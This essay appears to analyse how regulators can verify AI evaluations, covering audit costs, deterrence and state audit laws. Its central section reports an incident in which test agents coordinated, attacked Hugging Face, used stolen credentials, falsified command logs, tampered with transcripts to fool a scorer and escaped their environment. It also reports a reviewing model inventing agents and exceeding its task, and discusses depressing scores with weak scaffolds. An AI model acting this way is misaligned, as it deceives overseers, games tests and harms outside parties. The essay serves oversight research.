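Real penalties can be much smaller than that. Hyundai and Kia lost credits worth about $200 million and paid a further $100 million, a total of about 1.5 times the credits' value. Counting only those sums, the penalty would deter a company only if it thought it had more than a two-in-three chance of getting caught. This comparison is rough because it leaves out the payments to owners, the damage to the companies' reputations and any extra sales from the inflated labels. Volkswagen paid far more, but its software could recognise the official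 tests, so it may have thought its chance of getting caught was close to zero, in which case no realistic fine would have deterred it.

The assumption that a retest always reveals a wrong result is far too optimistic for AI evaluations. Suppose a developer uses a weak scaffold that cuts a model's true success rate on hacking tasks from 28.3% to 20%. With 60 tasks in each run, a rerun with a good scaffold would show a statistically significant gap only about 19% of the time. If the regulator has a 20% chance of choosing that result to retest, its chance of catching the problem is about 4%, and the penalty would have to be about 27 times the gain to deter the developer. Even if caught, the developer could say that the weak scaffold was an honest mistake.

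Repeated checks raise the chance of catching a developer that distorts its results. A developer that distorts one result in each of five model releases, with a 20% chance of getting caught each time, has a 67% chance of getting caught at least once.

A regulator can also reduce the gain from cheating. In Gujarat, engineers remeasured 20% of readings, and in the first year there was no set penalty for an inaccurate report. But auditors no longer had to please the plant to get paid or rehired, so they had much less to gain from lying. An AI regulator could similarly choose and pay the evaluators itself. The developer would still have its own reasons to want a low score, though, and a fine under a state AI law might be small compared with the profit from an earlier release.

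### Random or targeted checks?

The EPA picks some cars at random and others because they use new technology, have failed before or have drawn complaints. Targeted checks find more errors per test when the regulator has good clues, as the EPA did with the Elantra.

Suppose the regulator considers ten of the developer's 40 results suspicious, and three of the four wrong results are among them. If it retests four of the ten at random, it has an 83% chance of catching at least one error, compared with 61% if it retests eight of all 40 at random. If it also retests four of the other 30 at random, its chance rises to 86%.

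But a developer that knows what makes the regulator suspicious can put its false result where the regulator won't suspect it. If the only wrong result is among the other 30, a regulator that checks only suspicious results will never find it. Checking four of those 30 at random gives the regulator a 13% chance of finding it. Random checks also let the regulator estimate how often results are wrong overall, which it can't do from targeted checks because it chose those results for looking odd.

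The Volkswagen case shows how targeting can fail. The EPA paid little attention to diesels because there were few of them. Its inspector general later reported that remote-sensing data from Colorado had shown Volkswagen's abnormal emissions before the West Virginia study, but the agency used such data only occasionally. An AI regulator could collect similar clues from security firms that see attackers using a model, or from customers who find that it can do more than its developer reported.

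In Gujarat, the large number of readings just below the limit was suspicious even before anyone remeasured them, although plants that aimed to comply as cheaply as possible could have produced the same pattern. A regulator could likewise look for AI scores that cluster just below developers' thresholds. It would need many more results than it has now, because only a few companies publish such scores, and they use different tests and set their own thresholds.

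## What do audits and reruns cost, and who has the skills?

The number of results a regulator can check depends on the cost of each check, and few prices have been published. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) has the broadest set of figures. It reports how much staff time it takes to check one advanced model, as estimated in early 2024 by 11 people from AI developers, regulators, nonprofits and universities. The 11 stressed how uncertain their estimates were.

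### Staff, computing and delay

The table uses the staffing that the experts thought a check would need if the risks from AI looked high one to three years later, which is roughly now. The salary costs assume $182,000 a year, the average that Stein and colleagues found on Glassdoor for a deep learning engineer. They leave out overheads, and leading AI companies may pay much more.

| Check | Staff time | Salary cost | Main extra cost |
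|---|---|---|---|
| Review of a developer's risk and quality procedures | 5 to 38 person-weeks | $18,000 to $133,000 | Developer's staff time for interviews and questions |
| Standard automated benchmarks | 1 to 3 people for a week | $3,500 to $10,500 | Computing, especially for agents |
| Testing by outside experts, such as biologists | 10 to 100 people for a month | $150,000 to $1.5 million | Security |
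| Studies of how people use the model | 10 to 100 people for a month | $150,000 to $1.5 million | Paying participants |

By these estimates, running a simple benchmark takes less labour than reading a developer's paperwork. But the experts thought that judging the evidence from all the tests of one model would take 3 to 20 people another month, which is $46,000 to $303,000 in salaries.

The benchmark estimate is for sets of questions. Replicating an agent benchmark takes longer, because the checker has to get a scaffold working and read transcripts, and it uses far more computing. ARC Prize's two runs of GPT-6 Astra on its puzzle games cost about $19,000 and $26,000. The imaginary developer's 60 hacking tasks might need seven attempts each, and seven runs the size of ARC Prize's would cost between $132,000 and $183,000.

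Most of the cost of a trial with human participants can come from the number of people it needs. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model helps beginners with a laboratory task. It gives the model to half the participants, while the others have only the internet. If 20% succeed without the model and 35% with it, the regulator needs about 276 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each works for a week and earns $2,000, their pay alone comes to $552,000.

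Tests before release also have to fit the developer's schedule. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in 2025, but a year later it had ten working days with Claude Mythos 5.1, and Apollo had three days with Astra. Doing a month's expert testing in ten working days would take about twice as many people, so in practice the testers do less. Auditors can review records after release without delaying it, but their findings then come too late to stop it.

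Outside testers also need good security, because a test that finds a way to misuse a model produces dangerous information. Stein and colleagues recommend security clearances for anyone who tests the inner workings of highly capable models. Even experienced evaluators such as METR make mistakes. According to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, an attacker found a METR application, written with AI, whose login check had silently stopped working. The attacker got an agent to reveal the key METR used to pay for a developer's models, then spent on METR's account for three weeks. METR did not notice, because its experiments normally use so much computing. A thief seeking a developer's secrets could do much more harm.

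### Six days at OpenAI

The clearest account of what a single check costs comes from METR's investigation of a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI agents attacked the platform in July 2026 while taking a hacking test. OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board, though each was supposed to work alone. About 700 of them joined the attack.

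The investigation was essentially a process audit, because the three investigators examined records and could not rerun the main model. That model, an internal research model, accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had shut it down after the break-in and said its own researchers could not use it either.

OpenAI planned for the investigators to spend two days at its offices in late July. They then returned twice in August, for six days in total, mostly because the first records were incomplete. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI searched for agents that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. To check whether the set was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the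 transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, though small parts of most transcripts were missing. Wijk and colleagues wrote that each return visit had substantially deepened their understanding, so stopping on schedule would have made the audit considerably worse.

The transcripts had about as much text as 10,000 novels, according to Semafor. At eight hours a novel, one person would need about 40 working years to read them, which would cost $7.3 million in salary. The investigators instead used agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which consumed about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI supplied free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, and about 5% of the estimated salary cost.

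Audits can be expensive even though the auditor does not have to run the model. The audit at OpenAI used around 15 times as much computing, by price, as ARC Prize's more expensive run of Astra, though an audit of 60 short runs may still be cheap. Three people working on site for six days would earn about $12,600 at the salary above, so the computing cost far more than their time at OpenAI, though they also spent many days writing the report. Auditors' costs will probably keep shifting towards computing as agents work for longer and produce more to read.

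### What did the AI readers do to the findings?

The investigators tried to check the AI's work by hand, but its reports ran to more than a thousand pages, were often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they had to defer substantially to the AI and that this weakened their conclusions.

First, the AI made errors and poor judgement calls. The investigators did not notice some of them for some time, and they expect that others remain. They thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

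Second, the AI often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case that Semafor describes, it did not clearly identify an agent's use of stolen credentials as malicious. The investigators worried that its summaries made the agents' reasoning look better than it was, or exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

Third, the AI could have lied. GPT-5.6 Sol made up about 5% of the agents in the incident and had helped other agents do things it knew were outside its task. The investigators saw no specific case of it lying to them, but were not confident they would have caught one.

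These problems affect some findings more than others. A person can check the number of agents on the message board against the board's own records. Checking what the agents were trying to do is much harder, because it requires reading long passages of reasoning in context. One such finding is that whenever the investigators saw agents reasoning about altering their transcripts, the agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, not people. This is one of the most important findings for anyone deciding how worried to be, and an overly charitable reader could easily get it wrong.

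In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, the agents had also falsified part of the record of what they ran, so that the log showed one command when they had run another. The investigators found small experiments that were easy to spot, but could not rule out subtler ones. An auditor of an AI developer therefore has to consider that the model, as well as the staff, may have altered the logs.

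According to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), Greenblatt called the investigation a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told reporters that the field was using "currently flawed tools to supplement completely inadequate human time". TNW also pointed out that the company under investigation had funded the work and made the AI tool it used. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported the researchers' warning that relying on the company's AI could weaken the investigation.

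The investigators say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI, and the arithmetic above supports this claim. But that does not explain why they had to use a model involved in the incident to read the transcripts. Reading a sample with another company's model would have shown whether the two models disagreed, and METR had recommended using several models for important scans when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report in March. More human time would also have helped, and doubling the on-site work would have added only about $12,600 in salaries to a $400,000 computing bill.

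### Who can do the work?

The skills needed depend on the kind of check. Stein and colleagues suggest compliance auditors for reviewing a developer's governance, machine learning engineers for benchmarks, specialists in both AI and the relevant field for tests of dangerous abilities, and social scientists for studies of users. Engineers cost more than auditors. In the Glassdoor salary data they collected, an accountant earned $95,000, about half what a deep learning engineer earned.

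A process audit of AI evaluations needs more than compliance skills, however. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team must match the development team role for role, because nobody can audit a role they do not understand. He added that auditors need access to people above all, since handing them a million documents can be as useless as handing them none. The Hugging Face investigators had both documents and access to people. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who also explained how the company had put the records together.

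No standard defines a competent AI auditor, so it is hard to say how many organisations have these skills. The same few names recur in developers' reports, including METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. Many more companies test AI for business customers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) names the defence contractor Booz Allen as one of them. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, said that many existing evaluations measure only performance. They leave out, for example, how often a model writes insecure software. A firm that is good at comparing chatbots for a bank may know little about testing whether a model can help make a weapon.

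Demand for evaluators is growing, and developers and governments want the same people. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are both expanding their work with outside evaluators. In June 2026 the European Union set up a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whose alerts about dangerous general-purpose models can trigger the European Commission's investigative powers. TNW reports that at least 80% of the panel must come from the EU or its close European partners, which leaves at most 12 places for experts from elsewhere, including the United States, where several leading developers are based.

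### When do public bodies do the checking themselves?

Regulators in other industries have answered this question in different ways. Stein and colleagues compared nine systems of checking, eight American and one European. The systems covered aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, credit ratings, large online platforms, and the cyber security of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors.

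They split each check into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it, and recorded who did each part. In aviation, public bodies take a large part in all three. For radio devices, private firms collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks only those firms. Public bodies tended to do more of the work themselves when the information was sensitive, checking the company's claims was expensive, the risks were poorly understood, or an accident could hurt people outside the company. They also did more in industries with few companies, where the number of checks is manageable.

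Stein and colleagues rated each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on these and other factors, and averaged the ratings. They then estimated how many public staff an AI regulator would need to match each industry's number of public staff per dollar of revenue, assuming an American AI industry with revenue of $25 billion a year.

| What the public body oversees | Average rating | Its staff for this work | Equivalent for AI |
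|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants' cyber security | 2.66 | 40 | 1,250 to 2,000 |
| Aircraft | 2.43 | 1,800 | 600 to 900 |
| Medical devices | 2.29 | 1,200 | 100 to 200 |
| Power grids' cyber security | 1.86 | Under 30 | 250 to 400 |
| Credit ratings | 1.50 | 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Under 30 | Under 30 |

Researchers concluded that if AI is as risky as the highest-risk industries, a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU may need hundreds of public staff to check it. In that case, government staff or publicly appointed experts should run the tests that need deep access to a model or involve national security. Private firms could review governance and security and run ordinary benchmarks under government supervision. How much testing the government does itself also determines whom it needs to hire. More than 70% of the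 FDA's medical device reviewers are technical specialists, whereas a regulator that only supervises private auditors can employ more generalists.

The staffing numbers are very rough, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. The nuclear figure scales up 40 people by a guess at how much American nuclear plants spend on cyber security. The figure for company accounts includes officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission but not the staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms. Revenue is also a poor guide to how many models need testing. If the AI industry's revenue doubled because more people used the same models, this method would double the staff even though there were no more models to test.

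The study also describes what regulators do, without measuring whether it works. Public bodies might check aircraft themselves because private checks would be dangerous, or because of political decisions made decades ago. The case for treating AI like aviation depends on how dangerous AI is, which is disputed. Stein and colleagues gave AI an average rating anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, which is from just above credit ratings to above nuclear cyber security.

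The argument about access is stronger because it does not depend on the average. A private evaluator that tests whether a model can design a pathogen needs staff with security clearances, a secure site and the developer's permission. A government can grant clearances and pass a law requiring access. It may still lack engineers, so Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies keep a pool of accredited outside experts to call on at short notice.

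### Who pays the evaluators, and who chooses them?

METR does not take payment from developers for its assessments, but it accepts free use of their models. At $400,000 for one investigation, free use is a substantial subsidy, and a developer could limit an inquiry by offering less. In the Hugging Face case, when the investigators asked, OpenAI raised the limits on how fast they could use its model.

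OpenAI had more control over the scope. It set the dates and agreed to seven questions, which excluded the attack on its own infrastructure, the effectiveness of its safeguards and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. It could also remove any non-public information from the report and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, though the investigators' private report to OpenAI had over 100. The investigators described redactions in the text where the two sides could agree on wording, and said that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR (2026) had worked under similar terms in June, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published.

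The need to keep companies cooperative affected some judgement calls, as it did in METR's Frontier Risk Report. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, though they stood by their substantive conclusions.

In September 2026 the argument turned to evaluators' personal and political ties. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies. Critics also singled out people at METR and elsewhere for their links to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has long taken AI's dangers seriously. A lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A researcher had also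 just left Anthropic for METR.

METR replied that it takes no funding from the leading developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation finished. Companies and safety officials added that AI research is a small, close-knit field, and that people who have worked at a developer are well placed to test its models. The timing is a good answer for this investigation, but not for future work on OpenAI.

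The complaints about politics and company ties concern opposite biases. An evaluator who shares the effective altruists' worries might exaggerate a danger, while one with friends at the company might play it down. Nobody has shown that either happened in the Hugging Face report. Replacing METR with a consultancy would reduce the concern about politics, but could worsen the one about company ties if the consultancy also wanted the developer as a customer. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, which would entrust rivals with each other's secrets.

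Anthropic has proposed putting evaluators inside a company, which would give them the access to people that Chiodo wants. But he thinks the plan is naive, because auditors who have a desk at the company and go for drinks with its staff will find it harder to criticise them. In Krywko's article, Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called such arrangements "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators every few months would help, but each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

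A regulator could remove some of these pressures by choosing the evaluators and paying them from a central fund, as the Gujarat experiment did for pollution auditors. Stein and colleagues recommend funding outside auditors from a mix of public money and industry fees. But evaluators chosen this way would want to please the regulator to get more work. The fund would also have to cover computing, because otherwise evaluators would still depend on the developer's free credits. Ten investigations a year as large as the Hugging Face one would need about $4 million in credits at OpenAI's prices.

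## Why did California drop mandatory audits, and what have states done since?

Until July 2026, no US state required developers of the most advanced AI models to hire outside auditors. California lawmakers had earlier included yearly audits in two bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first in 2024, and legislators removed the audits from the second in 2025 to satisfy its opponents. Illinois then passed an audit mandate, while California set up a system of voluntary audits.

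### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), written by Senator Scott Wiener, covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost over $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these at a cost of more than $10 million. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

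Before it began training a model, a developer had to write a safety protocol that described how it would test the model. The protocol's requirements had to be objective and specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed them. This would have partly answered Cotra's objection that AI companies make no claims that anyone could audit. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one.

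The developer also had to record its tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure" and keep these records for as long as the model was available, plus five years. The imaginary developer would have had to write down its 60 tasks, the checkpoint, the scaffold, the number of attempts and how it handled crashed runs. *Evaluation Cards* found that published results almost never include such settings. But the bill did not require developers to publish the records or give outsiders access to the model, so even someone with the instructions might have been unable to run the test.

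From January 1, 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check that it was complying with these duties. The auditor would have had access to unredacted documents and reported on the steps the developer had taken to comply, any violations, and its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had enough authority. The developer would have had to publish a redacted version of the report and give the Attorney General the full one on request.

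This was a process audit. The auditor had to establish whether the developer had done what the bill and the developer's own protocol required, but did not have to run the model. An auditor might well have found the imaginary developer's crashed runs. The bill made it easier for somebody to run those tasks again, but did not require anyone to do so.

Developers had to start hiring auditors a year before a state agency's January 1, 2027 deadline to issue binding rules for the audits. In the meantime, auditors were to follow "best practices for auditors", but few such practices existed for AI.

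If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

### Why did Newsom veto it?

Supporters of the bill pointed to the size of the danger and doubted that companies would police themselves. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators, opened with a letter from current and former employees of leading AI companies. They warned of risks as severe as a loss of control over AI "potentially resulting in human extinction". They also argued that the companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, which is the basic reason for wanting an outside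 auditor.

AI companies disagreed about the bill. OpenAI opposed it and wanted federal rules instead of state ones. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Other critics worried about the bill's effect on open-weight models, because it made developers take reasonable care over copies that other people had modified, and a company cannot supervise everyone who downloads its weights.

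A broader objection was that nobody yet knew enough to write good rules. The same committee's *SB 53* (July 2025), an analysis of Wiener's next bill, describes critics who thought the evidence was too limited and feared that early safeguards would stifle innovation. It contrasts their view with a warning in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that acting early on thin evidence might prove useless but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared.

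Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted the need for safety protocols and serious consequences for bad actors. But he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He also wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

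None of these reasons concerned audits in particular. An auditor could check a developer's records the same way whether the law selected developers by training cost or by some better measure. The audit requirement failed because it was part of the bill Newsom vetoed.

### How SB 53 lost its audits

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose a better approach. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), came out in June and summarized its principles as "trust but verify". The state would let companies design their own safety practices but require them to disclose enough for others to check. The report also recommended third-party assessments.

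Wiener's new bill, SB 53, was meant to put the report into law. In July 2025 the Assembly's privacy committee added a yearly outside audit of whether each large developer was following its own safety protocol. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said developers would define and publish their own protocols, "and then they will have to follow them" (Bloomberg Law, *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition*, 2025). The audits would not start until 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

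By September the audits had gone. The committee's *SB 53* (September 2025), an analysis of the amended bill, lists their removal among several changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another industry association opposed it unless legislators amended it. The changes that matter most for checking evaluations are these:

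| Subject | After the July committee vote | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Reproducibility | Developer describes how far outsiders could reproduce its risk assessments | No such duty |
| Outside testing, in the report on each model | Results of tests by hired outsiders, how much access they had, and any limits on what they could disclose | A summary of how far outside evaluators were involved |
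| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, and organisations that help assess the risks | Employees who work on the risks |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million |

The audit requirement is the best-known provision that was dropped, but those in the next two rows may matter as much. A duty to describe access and restrictions would have covered much of the information that METR now volunteers about its work with Anthropic and OpenAI, and that many other reports omit. It would have placed very little burden on developers.

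Some changes made the bill stricter. The July version counted a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, and the September version lowered that to 50. The September version also explicitly requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes.

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after his veto, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and most of the duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the September text, these large developers must:

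- publish a framework that explains how they set and assess danger thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside assessors and secure their models' weights, and review it every year;
- publish a transparency report with each new model, which summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months;
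- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
- give employees who work on these risks a way to raise concerns anonymously, and not retaliate against those who go to the authorities.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it sets no standard for the tests themselves. A developer must explain whether and how it assesses a risk, and it can use the kind of system card developers already publish as its transparency report.

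### How can California catch a false report?

Suppose the imaginary developer ran five sets of hacking tasks and put only the lowest score in its transparency report. This would probably count as a misleading statement, which is illegal. But SB 53 doesn't require anyone to inspect the logs, and the published number would look ordinary.

The state's best chance of finding out would be through an employee. An engineer on the evaluation team who knew about the other four sets could tell the Attorney General, and SB 53 would protect that engineer from retaliation. Such reports can be effective, as when the FDA learned about Cetero's false records from people who worked there. But someone has to know about the problem and be willing to risk a career over it, even with that protection. SB 53 gives no such protection to an outside evaluator who notices something wrong while working under a non-disclosure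 agreement.

An honest mistake is harder to punish, because the ban on misleading statements exempts those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption would probably cover a developer whose staff scored 12 crashed runs as failures without thinking much about it. An auditor would have been useful in this case, because the developer needs someone to point out the error more than it needs a fine.

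Outsiders can also compare a developer's published documents with each other. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The group claimed that OpenAI had released the model without keeping the commitments in its own framework, which SB 53 had just made legally binding. OpenAI disputes this. The group did not need internal records to make the complaint, because SB 53 requires companies to publish their frameworks. This method would not reveal a wrong score if the report was consistent with the framework.

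Incident reports provide less information than one might expect because the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Most of the categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so it would probably count only under the remaining category, which covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether the break-in meets that definition.

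This leaves the Attorney General's ordinary investigative powers, which California has now used. In August, the California Department of Justice (2026) opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and on September 29 it subpoenaed OpenAI. The state sued on November 16. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment, and broke its own internal policies. The first page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but does not mention SB 53.

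The state says in its complaint that its subpoenas produced public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications", and that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state says OpenAI did tell the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the state's allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

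If the state's account is right, its lawyers got much less from subpoenas than three invited investigators got from OpenAI in six days, when the company handed over nearly 1,200 transcripts. A company can limit what invited researchers ask, but anything it gives a prosecutor may come up in court. Subpoenas are a poor substitute for routine inspection because they come after something has gone wrong and the company has good reason to answer them narrowly.

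The penalty does little to make up for this. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company with the fullest duties. If a developer thinks it has a 20% chance of getting caught, a $1 million fine will deter it only when it stands to gain less than $200,000 from a false report. Releasing a leading model a week earlier could easily be worth more. The state can seek other remedies under other laws, as it has with OpenAI, and bad publicity may worry a developer more than any of these remedies.

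### Is there any "verify" in "trust but verify"?

Critics of SB 53 object that it still relies on trusting developers but dropped most of the verification. Its defenders have a reasonable reply, made most fully by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. The report argues that if policymakers write detailed rules too early, they may get stuck with bad ones, and if they wait, the public may suffer serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules. It relies on companies to design their own safety practices because they have most of the technical expertise, and it requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices so that public bodies can check it.

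In their account of the law's first year, they are more worried than this argument might suggest. They write that once-hypothetical risks are now documented, since models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious. They say that California needs to go further than SB 53, strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

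Singer and the other writers concede much of the critics' point here, though they have good reason to defend the law. Singer was a lead writer of the 2025 report on which SB 53 is based, and co-writer Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was one of the report's three leaders. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group now works at OpenAI. A third contributor has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

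The defence justifies SB 53's approach to safety practices better than it justifies the lack of audits. It may well be too early to tell every developer which hacking test to run, but it is much less clear why it would be too early to check that a developer ran the test it described. That check would not write any particular method into law, and it would produce the kind of evidence the law is supposed to generate.

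### New York drops its audits and Illinois adopts them

An early draft of New York's RAISE Act also required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but the law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 does not. Like California's SB 53, it relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

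Illinois, by contrast, enacted SB 315 in July 2026, which requires yearly third-party audits of large developers of advanced models from 2028, two years earlier than California's deleted clause would have. MLex (2026), a news service that covers regulation, calls it the first state law in the US to require such audits, and reports that its supporters hope it will become a national baseline. Developers usually run one set of evaluations for the whole country, so an Illinois audit could also inform people elsewhere if they can see the results.

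OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois law, arguing that more capable systems need new standards. This is a change for OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047 in 2024. It may be worried about its newer models. It might also prefer to help write a baseline it can accept, given that it could otherwise face different rules in many states. We can't infer much from the companies' support about how strict the audits will be, and nobody will know until auditors have published some.

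### California's voluntary auditors

In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills that create a profession of AI auditors but do not require any developer to hire one. MLex reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed these bills as well.

The first bill, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. A registered auditor must not have a financial, business or employment tie to the client that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though it may accept reasonable payment for the audit. It cannot audit its own work or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

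The rules on audit reports are stricter than any that developers and their evaluators now have to follow. An auditor must describe the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in its evidence or access. It must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

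The rules on changing jobs got weaker as the bill progressed. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of finishing the audit. The final version only bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job with the client while they are working on the audit. An auditor could therefore join the developer right after signing the report, and one who hoped to do so would have a reason to be lenient.

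The other bill, *SB 813* (CalMatters' copy, 2026), deals with a more expert group called independent verification organisations. By January 1, 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for their technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence. A developer can pay such an organisation at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

Both laws define a covered AI audit as one "conducted to assess internal controls, processes, or systems" that are "implemented for an AI system or model" and are "necessary for compliance with state law". The definition does not require the auditor to test the model. An auditor might still run the model to check one of the developer's controls, for instance by trying to get past the filter that is supposed to block requests for help with hacking. An independent test of how well the model can hack, not tied to a particular control, seems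 to fall outside the definition.

An earlier version of SB 813 defined the audit more broadly, as an assessment of whether the system or model itself "meets minimum safety, efficacy, reliability, or security requirements" in state law. A regulator could hardly have judged that without test results. The final text has the audit assess the internal controls instead. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also describes an earlier plan for the state to publish an "advanced safety standard" for models that substantially exceed the minimum, which the final law does not contain.

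SB 813 leaves some room for testing outside the definition. An organisation seeking state recognition must show that it can assess a model's risks, and must list the benchmarks, metrics and methods it plans to use. Developers could therefore hire a recognised organisation to run tests as well as audit controls. But the law explicitly does not require any company to hire one or undergo an audit.

The incentive to volunteer for an audit also shrank as SB 813 was revised. Early versions would have let state-approved private bodies certify models, and a developer whose certified model hurt someone could have used the certificate as a defence in court. Under a later version, the certificate would only have created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a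 case.

Fewer developers will probably hire auditors as a result, but the change was still sensible. Because a certificate would have protected developers from lawsuits, they would have had a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. PIP's breast implants show that a certificate can mean little even when it offers no such protection.

### Do the standards and the auditors exist?

Industry groups argue that mandatory audits are premature because there are no agreed standards to audit against and too few people are qualified to do the work. The legislators who wrote the 2030 start date into SB 53 partly accepted this argument. AB 1405 also partly reflects it, requiring auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

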